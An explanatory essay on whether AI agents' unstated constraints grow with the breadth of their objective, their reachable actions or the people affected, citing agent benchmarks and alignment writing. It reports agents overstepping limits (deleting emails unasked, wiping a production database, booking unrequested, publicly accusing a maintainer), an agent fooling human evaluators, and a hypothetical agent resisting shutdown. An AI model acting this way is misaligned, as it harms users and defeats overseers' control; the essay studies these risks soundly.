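# Do unstated constraints grow with the breadth of an AI agent's objective, its available actions, or the number of people affected?

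## What unstated constraints are and what might make them multiply

An AI agent is a program that can take actions as well as answer questions. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. People give agents tasks in ordinary language and leave most of the conditions unstated. For example, someone who asks a colleague to clear out a cupboard does not add that the cupboard next door should stay as it is. The colleague would assume this without being told, but an agent may not. Researchers have begun to test how agents handle such unstated constraints. A further question is whether the number of these constraints grows with the breadth of the objective, the range of actions open to the agent, or the number of people those actions affect.

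*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a set of tests of how agents handle expectations that users never state, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to "delete old documents to free up space". The paper observes that the request implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups, and that an agent which deletes the largest old files to gain the most space may destroy irreplaceable work. Hardly anyone making this request would think to specify how old a document must be, which folders to look in, or how much space is enough. They would be just as unlikely to tell the agent to keep tax records and signed contracts, to leave alone other people's files on the same drive, or to spare the backups, whose deletion would free a great deal of space at once.

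### The basic terms

The *principal*, a term from the law of agency, is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the American Law Institute's definition to AI agents, in which the principal agrees that another party will act on its behalf and under its control, and that party consents to do so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more widely and counts itself, the operators who build products on its models and the end users as principals. A particular task, though, normally comes from one of these parties, and the unstated constraints on the task are that party's.

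The *stated objective* is what the principal tells the agent to achieve. An *unstated constraint* is a condition on how the agent may achieve it that the principal would insist on but did not state.

The most important words in that definition are "would insist on", and they don't refer to harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a test that looks only for harmful consequences would score the agent as safe, but the agent made a decision that Emily had kept for herself.

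Principals differ in what they would insist on, so two people who type the same words can leave different constraints unstated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check each of their scenarios for expectations peculiar to its writer, but they concede that the scenarios may not represent users of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds.

An unstated constraint can require something as well as forbid it. In another of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent passes only if it also switches the sound to mono, centres the balance between left and right, and leaves the podcast playing. One could equally count mono sound as part of the request, since a listener with one earbud would otherwise hear only one channel of a stereo recording. The line between an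 objective and its constraints is not sharp, so anyone counting constraints has to decide where to draw it.

A *side effect* is a change in the world that the stated objective neither includes nor requires. Emily's missing promotions are a side effect. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage when an assistant understands its task but makes mistakes in carrying it out. Side effects and broken constraints overlap but are not the same. An agent that searches a drive leaves entries in a log, which is a side effect that nobody minds. If the agent deletes the only copy of an old contract, and the wording of the request covers that deletion, it is hardly a side effect, but it breaks a constraint that most principals would insist on.

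### Missing information and missing limits

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open something the agent needs to know to act as the principal wants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that maintain software systems, lists what may be missing: the correct operation, the object to perform it on, or how far it should reach. Underspecified requests are normal, and developers expect agents to cope with them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a model that fills in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

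Filling in details works well when an instruction lacks task information, but poorly when it lacks a limit. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks with simulated tools, and they distinguished these two gaps in their instructions to the model that graded the agents. Task information is missing when a user asks the agent to send an email and gives the recipient's name but no address. A limit is missing when a user asks the agent to clean the Documents folder without saying to keep the important files.

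An agent that lacks an address can't send the email until it searches for the address or asks, but an agent that hasn't been told the limit can empty the folder and report success. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates gaps in the goal, in the context (which inputs and sources to use) and in the constraints (which actions, access and approvals the principal allows, and what the agent must preserve). In its tests, gaps in the constraints barely reduced the share of finished tasks but sharply reduced compliance.

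Being allowed to fill in missing information also doesn't allow an agent to do more than the user asked. *MobileGrail* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on agents that operate mobile phones, describes a user who asks for the address of a hotel reservation in tomorrow's calendar entry. The request covers looking up the address in the booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, *MobileGrail* treats the forwarding as a new operation that the user never authorised. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent failures that involve no attacker, includes a simpler case in which a user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one of them. This breaks a constraint on which operations the agent may perform. If the user had asked for a booking, submitting the order without confirming the final price, the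 date or the cancellation policy would still have broken a constraint on how the agent may perform a requested operation.

The distinction between missing information and unstated limits is not sharp. Ji and colleagues use phrases such as "the old one" where several objects fit the description, and an agent that guesses wrongly may delete something the principal wanted to protect. The "old" in "old documents" is ambiguous in the same way. But the two kinds of gap can grow separately. A principal could add a page of file names and dates to a request without stating any more of the limits.

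### Three senses of breadth

*Breadth* is how wide the stated objective is, and people who call a mandate broad may mean any of three things.

An objective is *permissive* if many outcomes count as success. "Free up some space" is permissive because the agent could succeed by compressing photographs, uninstalling a game or deleting documents. An objective is *ambitious* if the agent must change a great deal to reach it. "Move all four million files in the archive to the new server and keep the folder structure" is ambitious but hardly permissive, because only one final arrangement counts as success. An objective is *open-ended* if the work is never finished. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, mention a household robot whose job is to keep the food supply replenished. The robot has to learn what the household eats, inspect the fridge and cupboards, find sellers, order what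 is missing and put it away, and its job continues after every delivery.

A task can have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an open-ended task that is neither permissive nor ambitious. The request "Bring me any sandwich" is permissive but not ambitious. The claim that broad mandates carry more unstated constraints could therefore be right about open-ended tasks and wrong about permissive ones, so evidence about one sense of breadth does not settle whether the claim holds for the others.

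The word "narrow" is also ambiguous. A request can be narrow in its ends, as in "get X", or in its means, as in "do these three steps". A passenger in a driverless taxi names a single address, which is about as narrow as an end can be, but does not choose the lanes, the speeds or the distance to keep from cyclists. Chai and Railton remark that such cars could never work as taxis for the public if riders had to specify every action. By contrast, a principal who says "open the folder named 2019, select the file draft.doc and delete it" has also chosen the means and left the agent few decisions. Some of the disagreement about whether narrow tasks are safe may come from this ambiguity, with one side thinking of prescribed steps and the other of a single goal that the agent must work out how to reach.

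Restricting an agent to narrow means makes delegation less useful, because people delegate partly when they cannot, or do not want to, work out the steps themselves. Chai and Railton go further and say that a user may be unable to specify all the plans and sub-goals in advance, especially under uncertainty.

### Reachable actions and affected parties

Breadth belongs to the wording of a request. The other two candidates depend on the situation in which the agent receives it.

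*Reachable actions*, also known as the agent's action space, are everything the agent can do given its tools, access permissions and skill. They can include actions the agent is not authorized to take. As Zhang and colleagues put it, an agent's ability to delete the files in a workspace does not grant it permission to delete them. Skill matters because an agent that can write its own scripts can do more with the same access than one that cannot.

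Human review also changes what an agent can do alone. Some coding agents ask for approval before each action, others approve low-risk edits automatically, and others run without approval. Ji and colleagues note that the action space expands as review decreases. Even when review is required, it may not limit the agent much. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see.

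*Affected parties* are the people and organisations, besides the principal, whose interests the agent's actions affect. Some are visible in the task. For example, an agent that forwards a project's email thread to a new supplier may expose what colleagues wrote about pricing. Others are affected because the agent goes beyond the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, describes a case in which the maintainer of a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had generated it. The agent then looked up information about the maintainer, whose only role in the task was to review the code, and published a post that accused him of discrimination.

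The actions available to an agent and the people affected can each change while the wording of the request stays the same. The table shows "delete old documents to free up space" in four settings.

| Where the agent works | What it can do | Whom it can touch besides the principal | A condition that starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private folder | Delete the files in the folder | Nobody | Keep the active projects |
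| The same folder, plus the backup drive | Delete the files and their backups | Nobody | Leave the last backup alone |
| A folder that a team shares | Delete the files in the folder | The team | Ask before deleting a colleague's draft |
| A company's storage, with administrator rights | Delete any file, database or backup | Staff and customers | Keep the records that customers rely on |

The folder with backups differs from the private folder only in the actions the agent can reach, and the team's folder differs from it only in who is affected. In practice, reachable actions and affected parties often grow together, which makes it hard to tell from real incidents which one added the unstated constraints. Ji and colleagues recount the 2026 case of PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for trials. The agent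 deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. The agent's access to the live system increased both the actions it could take and the number of people it could affect.

### Why the answer matters, and four answers to it

If the number of unstated constraints depends on the breadth of the agent's objective, people can make agents safer by keeping tasks short and specifying them closely. If it depends instead on the available actions or the number of people affected, a short task offers little protection by itself, and limits on tools and access do more. The choice between these measures matters more as agents work for longer without input, because users have fewer chances to correct them. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, control shifts towards constraints that users set before the agent starts.

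Much of the dispute concerns *live* constraints, the ones that the agent could break while pursuing the stated objective. Four positions compete:

- Broader mandates carry more unstated constraints, because they leave the agent more to decide on the principal's behalf.
- Narrow requests leave just as much unsaid, because a person who asks for one particular thing still rules out almost none of the ways of getting it.
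- Constraints follow what the agent can do, because a condition only needs stating once the agent has the means to break it.
- Constraints follow who is affected, because every further person or organisation within reach has interests that the principal would want the agent to respect.

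## The case that broader mandates carry more unstated constraints

The idea that an AI system is safer with a limited job predates agents built on language models. Its best-known statement is *Task-directed AGI*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work from the mid-2010s whose main author on AI was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The article contrasts two designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgment, while a task-directed AGI carries out a series of orders from its users, each limited in scope.

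### Bounded tasks

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Paint this car pink" is a task because nothing remains to be done once the car is pink. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any time, and more effort always produces a better result.

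Yudkowsky argues for tasks partly because their designers would have less to explain. A Sovereign decides for itself what would be good, so anything that people value may bear on its decisions, and its designers would have to convey all of it. A task-directed system needs only the conditions that matter to its task. It would still be hard to describe a way to "cure cancer" without killing the patients or causing other side effects, but Arbital suggests that such a description "might be simpler than an adequate description of all normative value". Even so, moving from Sovereigns to tasks might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

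This comparison shows only that the whole of human value is larger than one task within it, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show that a medium-sized mandate carries more unstated constraints than a small request. Curing cancer also isn't a narrow objective in the ordinary sense, because although it has an end, it is about as ambitious as an objective can be.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates how much a bounded but ambitious task leaves unsaid. It gives a preliminary list of constraints on a system told to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The system must not paint everything else as well to be sure of catching every car, use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, or release self-replicating machines that continue after the last car is painted. It must not shoot or run over people who stand in the way, or use poisonous paint.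 It should stop safely when someone tells it to, take no more resources than the job needs, and ask before it develops new technology.

Suppose the task were to paint only the user's own car. The agent would still have to avoid using poisonous paint, avoid running people over, and provide a way to stop the work. The conditions on self-replicating machines and new technology would matter much less, because painting one car requires neither. The user would also not need other owners' consent, a condition that Arbital's list omits even for the larger task. The larger task therefore carries more conditions. Most of the extra ones come from its ambition, while the need for consent comes from the number of people affected. But the list grows slowly, gaining only a handful of conditions as the number of cars rises more than a billionfold.

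### Assigned tasks and open-ended agents

Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) draws a similar contrast between two ways of developing advanced AI. On the dangerous path, a system improves itself without guidance, gains broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals, and makes and carries out plans of global scope. On the safer path, systems with specialised knowledge look for solutions to the problems they are given, use the computing resources people assign to them, and finish each task by delivering an answer. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described existing AI systems as working "in bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines the opposite as an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

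Drexler's two paths differ in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the safety comes from the narrow assignment. A system that only delivers answers can't delete a file or spend money, however broad the question. A system that answers "How might we cure cancer?" in writing could break far fewer constraints than one that sets up laboratories.

Drexler also warned that people could build a risky system out of safe components. A charity might have one agent write appeals, another choose recipients and a third schedule messages. Each could stay within its assignment while a recently bereaved supporter received ten appeals in a week. The director would object, but the constraint this breaks applies to the fundraising as a whole and appears in none of the three assignments. When a broad mandate is divided into narrow tasks, its constraints can therefore still apply without any agent being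 in a position to notice them.

### From a wider goal to more constraints

*Give Agents Objectives With Boundaries*, a recent developer's guide, applies the same idea to everyday delegation. It warns that under fully open-ended delegation "the agent may expand scope, choose unsafe actions, or optimize the wrong outcome". *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) is more theoretical. It argues that open-ended AI behaviour involves many objectives and constraints, and that the system must work out from the context which of them apply. Its proposed framework still lacks empirical validation.

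The charity's director could ask an agent either to send receipts to last month's donors or to increase donations. Sending receipts takes a list of donors, a template and an email account. To increase donations, the agent might research wealthy prospects, write appeals, buy advertising, organise a raffle and negotiate with sponsors. Each activity has its own norms. Supporters expect the charity not to pry into their private lives, raffles have legal rules, and a sponsor's name can damage the charity's reputation. The work also continues for months while the charity's circumstances change. The director can't foresee all of this at the outset and will be absent for most of the decisions.

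A more ambitious objective adds subgoals only when it requires more varied work. An agent that sends receipts to 50,000 donors rather than 50 does the same thing more often, under the same few conditions. A mistake would affect more people, but the director would have hardly anything to add to the instructions. To raise ten times as much money, however, the agent would probably need methods that the charity has never used.

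A more permissive objective can bring more unstated constraints or fewer. "Increase donations" allows many methods, each with its own conditions, so many conditions could matter. But the agent has to respect only the conditions that apply to the method it chooses, and a permissive objective often allows a harmless method, such as repairing a broken link on the charity's website. If the director had insisted on a raffle, a less permissive request, the agent would have had to follow the rules on raffles.

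Norms also overlap between activities. Honesty, privacy and care with the charity's money apply to appeals, advertisements and sponsorship alike, so the tenth activity probably adds fewer new constraints than the second. Variety also makes it harder for the agent to recognise which norms apply. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* concedes that a component that selects the relevant objectives may perform well on familiar categories but fail on novel tasks. Such a failure makes the agent more likely to break constraints but doesn't add to their number.

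How long the work takes matters most when the objective is open-ended. In *Problem Statement*, a draft submitted for discussion among internet engineers, Yossif (2026) observes that a person authorises an intent at one time and the agent acts on it later. A director who approves a series of appeals in March may want them stopped in June, after a flood has made many of the donors homeless. Even a careful director would not have thought in March to write "send nothing to these towns in June". A request that the agent finishes in ten minutes leaves little time for such changes. This is the most convincing part of the case, although one could reply that the director had one general condition all along, to stop when circumstances make an appeal offensive.

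The director's limited foresight affects how many constraints go unstated, not how many exist. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* mainly argues that current training methods would give powerful AI systems unwanted goals. It describes tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which people can specify only by their outcomes and whose obstacles are too novel and varied to predict. Its suggested test for a cancer cure is whether a treatment removes all the cancer cells from a patient's body, leaves the other cells intact and does the patient no other harm. This test protects the patient who receives the finished treatment but leaves out participants in the earlier trials.

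Even with small requests, people can't foresee everything that might go wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building goes wrong in ways that the person wishing never thought to exclude. But the principal of a small task can rule out many side effects by adding "and change nothing else". The low-impact agents proposed on Arbital are meant to extend this idea by avoiding all large impacts, which may be easier to identify than bad ones. This approach suits objectives that require little change. A cure for cancer would alter hospitals, pensions and how long people live, so its principal would have to say which large changes are welcome. More ambitious objectives therefore make constraints harder to cover with one general instruction, even when they don't add many new ones.

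### Work without an end

An objective with a clear end can still give an agent a reason to continue, so the danger of an agent never finishing doesn't seem limited to open-ended objectives. Arbital's example is the broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which fills a cauldron and keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the cauldron must be at least 90% full by 1 pm. The broomstick scores 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score, which equals the probability of meeting the target. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because the broomstick's camera or memory may be faulty. Another bucket raises it slightly, so pouring one always has a higher expected score than stopping.

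Arbital's remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out and do no more. This rule still permits too much, because a plan that floods the whole workshop also passes, and the rule doesn't limit what the broomstick does after 1 pm. Arbital adds that such an agent might rewrite itself into one that maximises its score, since that would also pass.

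In Nick Bostrom's version of the problem, an AI system must make exactly one million paperclips and keeps checking that it has done so, because its memories of making them could be false. A limit on scale alone doesn't solve this over-verification problem, so the goal also needs a time limit. A system that must make a million paperclips today gains nothing by counting them tomorrow, whereas "as soon as possible" sets no date after which checking becomes pointless. The cauldron example suggests that a deadline only contains the problem, though, since the broomstick had one and could still flood the workshop before 1 pm.

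A repeating goal may restrain an agent better than a single goal without a deadline. If an agent has to make ten million paperclips every year, seizing the world's resources to recount this year's output could provoke resistance that endangers next year's production. The open-ended goal is safer in this case, contrary to the general view that breadth adds danger. The agent is restrained only as long as it expects resistance to succeed often enough to matter.

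Over-verification makes an agent more likely to break its constraints, but it doesn't add any. The condition "don't flood the workshop" already applied at the first bucket. The argument also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which agents built on language models don't explicitly do. These agents can now be given something close to Arbital's bounded tasks. The newsletter Product Compass describes a command called /goal, which OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex in April 2026 and Anthropic added to Claude Code in May. The user sets a measurable completion condition, and the agent works towards it unaided. The newsletter counts eight parts of a user's intent, of which the command covers two and leaves six to the user. A job can therefore have a definite end even if the user has said little about how the agent may reach it.

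### Chances to ask

According to Arbital, one advantage of task-directed systems is that they can question their users before and during the work, if they notice an ambiguity. In the discussion of that proposal, alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would rapidly become impractical. He preferred agents that predict what a person would answer and ask only occasionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the predictions would be reliable at the most critical moments. He gave the example of an important objection that a person would raise in only one round of commands out of a hundred. An agent that predicts the most likely response in each round would predict silence every time, so the objection would never come up.

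A longer job has more points at which the agent could ask for guidance, but a person has time to review a smaller share of its decisions. Although this adds no constraints, it makes people less likely to catch a breach before the agent builds on it.

The timing of a question also affects how much the answer helps. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose that an answer at time *t* is worth at most VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*)), where VOI(0) is the answer's value at the start and C(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. To measure the effect, they supplied the missing information in 84 tasks after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected run.

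On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance rose to 0.78 if they learned it after 10% of the run and to 0.50 if they learned it after 30%, but learning it after 70% no longer helped. Learning a missing rule helped even later in the run. On software-repair tasks, agents that never received the rule scored 0.56, compared with 0.81 if they received it after 10% of the run and 0.68 if they received it after 90%.

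These results weaken the argument from lost chances, because a late question about a limit was still worth asking. But the scores measure whether the agent completed the task, so they would not reflect a file it deleted before learning the rule. The expected runs were also at most 121 actions long, much shorter than a mandate that lasts for months.

Agents often don't ask questions when they can. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which three models from late 2025 were free to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

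Harder tasks may lead an agent to ask more questions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that, as tasks become more complex, Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it pauses more than twice as often as they do, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. This is evidence against the simple claim that demanding mandates leave fewer chances to ask, but the number of questions doesn't show whether any were about limits.

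Tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that agents seldom recognise when they need to ask about missing constraints. When the instructions omitted the relevant constraints, agents complied with them in only 4.7% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimated that compliance would have risen to just 9.4% if every agent that asked a question had worked from complete instructions instead. When the instructions omitted the goal, the same calculation raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. Each run was limited to five minutes, so the agents had not been working long enough for users to lose touch with them, and they had the opportunity to ask. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the permitted operations and data access before describing the result they want.

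## The case that narrow requests leave just as much unsaid

Some argue that a request as narrow as "delete draft.doc" only seems to leave an agent almost nothing to decide, because the person making it has one sensible way of carrying it out in mind and doesn't notice the others. Philosophers and lawyers made this argument about requests between people long before anyone delegated work to software.

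### Orders that no list completes

Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argued that a sentence generally has a literal meaning only relative to a set of background assumptions. Many philosophers had held that literal meaning is independent of any context. His example is a restaurant order, for a hamburger in the 1978 essay and for a steak with fried potatoes in another version. The diner who orders the steak assumes, without mentioning it, that the restaurant won't deliver the meal to the diner's office, encase the steak in concrete, or spread it over the diner's head.

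The diner could add "not in concrete", but that still allows resin and ice. "On a plate, at this table" rules out the office and the head, but not a plate that another customer has just used. Each addition excludes only the problems the diner has thought of, which are very few because waiters don't do these things.

Other philosophers defended context-free meaning against Searle, but their dispute hardly matters for delegation, because the waiter needs to know how people eat in either case, and the order doesn't include that knowledge. If Searle is right, a steak in concrete doesn't fulfil the order, because the meaning of the words depends on assumptions about how people eat. If his critics are right, the words may cover the steak in concrete, and the diner is relying on an unstated constraint to rule it out.

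The jurist Francis Lieber had made a similar point in the 1830s, in a treatise on how to interpret laws and constitutions. A housekeeper hands a domestic some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things that the domestic has to work out:

- He should go soon, or at the usual hour the next day if the order comes in the evening.
- The money is for the meat and is not a present.
- He should buy the kind of meat that this household uses for soup.
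- He should get the best he can for a fair price.
- He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall.
- He should bring back the change.
- He should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat.
- The meat is for the family and not for him.

Stating all eight would not complete the order, because each would need specifications of its own. A domestic told to go to "the usual butcher" still wouldn't know what to do if the shop were closed, and "a fair price" depends on that day's market. Lieber mentions nursery stories about people so anxious to speak clearly that they keep adding explanations, never manage to ask for food, and starve.

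A later editor of Lieber's book added a real case. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman, Andrew Brown. The coroner's jury described the accident at length, down to the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of burning cinders. The court still found two gaps that invalidated the document. It dated Brown's presence on board but not the explosion, and "instantly died" didn't fix the time of his death. Even numbers can need interpreting. In another case the editor cites, a court read "a thousand" rabbits in a lease as 1,200.

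Lieber concluded that at some point a speaker must trust the listener's common sense and good faith. On this view, small orders usually work because the listener has these qualities, and the size of the order matters little. An agent without common sense could go wrong on the soup errand as easily as on a larger job.

But the errand doesn't show that small orders leave as much unsaid as large ones. Roughly half of Lieber's eight points supply missing information, such as which cut to buy. The others are limits: the man must not keep the money or the change, contaminate the meat, or eat it himself. A housekeeper who put him in charge of the kitchen for a year would leave these limits unstated too, along with others about suppliers, guests and the rest of the staff. The larger order therefore leaves more limits unstated, even if neither list could ever be completed.

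### A wish with no safe wording

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device with no common sense at all. This device, the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The user can also score outcomes so that better ones are less likely to trigger a reset. The pump does not otherwise restrict how the outcome comes about, so it can happen in any way that is physically possible and not too improbable.

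The user in the essay is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers strongly away from futures in which the user presses it. A burning beam falls on the user, who never reaches the button.

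If the user had forbidden explosions, the mother might instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The user could also require that she be alive, unburned and not traumatised, but some conditions involve trade-offs that are much harder to write down. The user would let the family dog die to save her, but would prefer a rescue that spared the dog. It is less clear whether the user would accept the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, or whether the answers would change if the mother had only eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

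This is a much stronger claim than Lieber's. The wish has a narrow goal, involving one person, one building and a few minutes, yet almost anything the user values could bear on how the pump fulfils it. If that is right, narrowing the objective doesn't shrink the set of values the device needs in order to be safe.

Yudkowsky's point in the essay concerned the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how much information it takes to specify them. This complexity matters for what someone would have to get a superintelligence to want, but it doesn't limit what the superintelligence could predict or understand. Some readers took the essay to claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand what people value. In a preface dated May 2024, Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation and pointed out that the central example isn't about an AI at all.

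The distinction matters because today's agents, unlike the pump, accept instructions in English. Any current language model can state that the user wants the mother alive, but that answers the objection only if the model also acts on that knowledge. When it does, leaving the condition unsaid causes no harm. The thought experiment can't show how often models do this, because the pump has no knowledge to act on.

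The essay also partly supports the opposing view. Yudkowsky writes that people can't predict which of their values they will need to judge the route a genie takes, and that this is especially true of wishes for something longer-term or wider-range than a rescue. So he holds both that no wish is safe with such a device and that wider wishes are worse.

### Small goals pursued too hard

The pump is imaginary, but a program that searches for high-scoring actions could produce similar results. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the same broomstick and cauldron as Arbital. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He finds two faults in the broomstick's program. The score counts only whether the cauldron is full and omits everything else that Mickey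 Mouse, the apprentice, cares about. The program also maximises the probability of success, which is why the broomstick keeps pouring.

A narrowly worded request can therefore lead to behaviour that isn't narrow. Soares adds that a large system with a limited task may contain parts that maximise something else, such as the efficient use of memory, and these parts can be open-ended.

His talk also says that the agent must let people stop it, a condition few would think to attach to a small chore. Switching off the broomstick makes the cauldron less likely to be full, so a capable enough broomstick has a reason to stop anyone from doing so. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes a similar point with a robot fetching milk. The robot takes the safer of two routes simply because it can't deliver milk if it is destroyed.

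The missing condition is difficult to add. Mickey could rewrite the score so that pressing a button changes the goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The broomstick would then have a reason to influence whether he presses it, depending on which goal is easier to achieve. Mickey could instead give both outcomes the same expected score, which removes the reason to interfere. But then the broomstick would have no reason to keep the button working and might build helpers that ignore it. Soares reported in 2017 that nobody had found a method that avoided all these problems.

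The cauldron example is better support than the soup errand for the claim that narrow requests leave "just as much" unsaid. Conditions such as letting people stop the work and taking no more resources than necessary apply to almost every task a maximising agent might receive, so they would make up a large part of the unstated constraints on small chores and large projects alike. Soares still recommends that developers begin with goals of limited scope, but he treats "don't try too hard" as something they must learn to build into the system, because a modest request doesn't guarantee it.

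A milder version of the problem occurs in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

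Krakovna and colleagues write that a better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A child told to "put the red one on the blue one" would need none of these criteria. They also collected around 60 examples of agents that met an objective as written but missed its purpose. In one, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to fool them by hovering the hand between the camera and the object.

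These are failures to state the objective, though, not broken constraints in the usual sense. The arm that flipped the block damaged nothing else, but it didn't do the job. The block task also seems to need only a handful of criteria, because it involves just two blocks. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the task, because designers are more likely to build false assumptions into the specification when a task is too complex for them to consider every detail.

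### The strawberry on the plate

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that a small task may be harder to define than everything a person wants, in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Rob Bensinger of MIRI had written that people should first use an AGI for limited tasks and only later attempt "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's informal account of what humanity ultimately wants.

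Kosoy doubted that the limited task was easier. She thought the concept of an agent's utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome, was natural and probably had a fairly short mathematical description. She did not consider "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" a natural concept, because "undesirable" hides a great deal of complexity.

Her argument depends on the difference between describing something and pointing to it. "The number on the back of this card" is a short phrase even if the number has a thousand digits. Similarly, "whatever this person values" might be short to define even if a full description of those values would fill a library. Someone who wants to exclude undesirable side effects must either list them, which may never end, or refer to what the person values. If only the second option works, the definition of the small task must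 include the definition of the person's values as well as the details about the strawberry.

Yudkowsky replied that if people had a utility function and anyone knew what it was, CEV would be unnecessary. The hard part is extracting what people want. Developers would have to train a dangerously intelligent system on data gathered while it was still safe, but it would later face options the data never covered. People's approval is also an unreliable guide, because such a system could deceive them or take them apart. He thought CEV was much harder to train into a system than corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction.

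Kosoy answered that an AI could infer what people value from the "programs" that were running in the physical world, including in human brains, before anyone switched it on, so nothing it did to people afterwards would change that evidence. She acknowledged that it isn't easy to define which programs are running, or which of them count as agents.

Bensinger thought the limited task was easier, but he conceded that it was "not necessarily strictly easier", for the reason Kosoy gave. His main concern was time, because he expected people to have only months or a few years between learning to build AGI and someone destroying the world with it. He thought a limited task could realistically work under that pressure. He also thought a slightly wrong version of CEV could do far more harm than a slightly wrong strawberry task. Later in the thread he called the strawberry problem "vastly easier" and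 said that more ambitious tasks can be much harder to align.

Another participant, John Wentworth, took a position closer to Kosoy's. He doubted that anyone could define limited impact without a lot of information about values, because the definition has to distinguish the changes people care about from those they don't. Even the simple clause "and change nothing else" depends on that distinction. Someone who fetches soup meat also changes the butcher's stock, the contents of a purse and the air in the street, but the housekeeper doesn't mind those changes.

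Bensinger suggested avoiding the question by limiting what the system thinks about, for example to a five-cubic-foot volume of space. Wentworth replied that side effects don't stop at the boundary. A system that built nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in a system as intelligent as physics allows, but thought the restriction could work if the system were only slightly more capable than people.

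In Bensinger's version of the task, an AGI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the level of their cells. The result is tiny and the task has a definite end, but completing it would require technology that nobody has. The task is therefore broad in the sense of being extremely ambitious, though it is neither permissive nor open-ended. The dangers that the participants had in mind come from the machinery needed to copy the strawberry, so we can learn little from them about an agent that takes a strawberry from the fridge.

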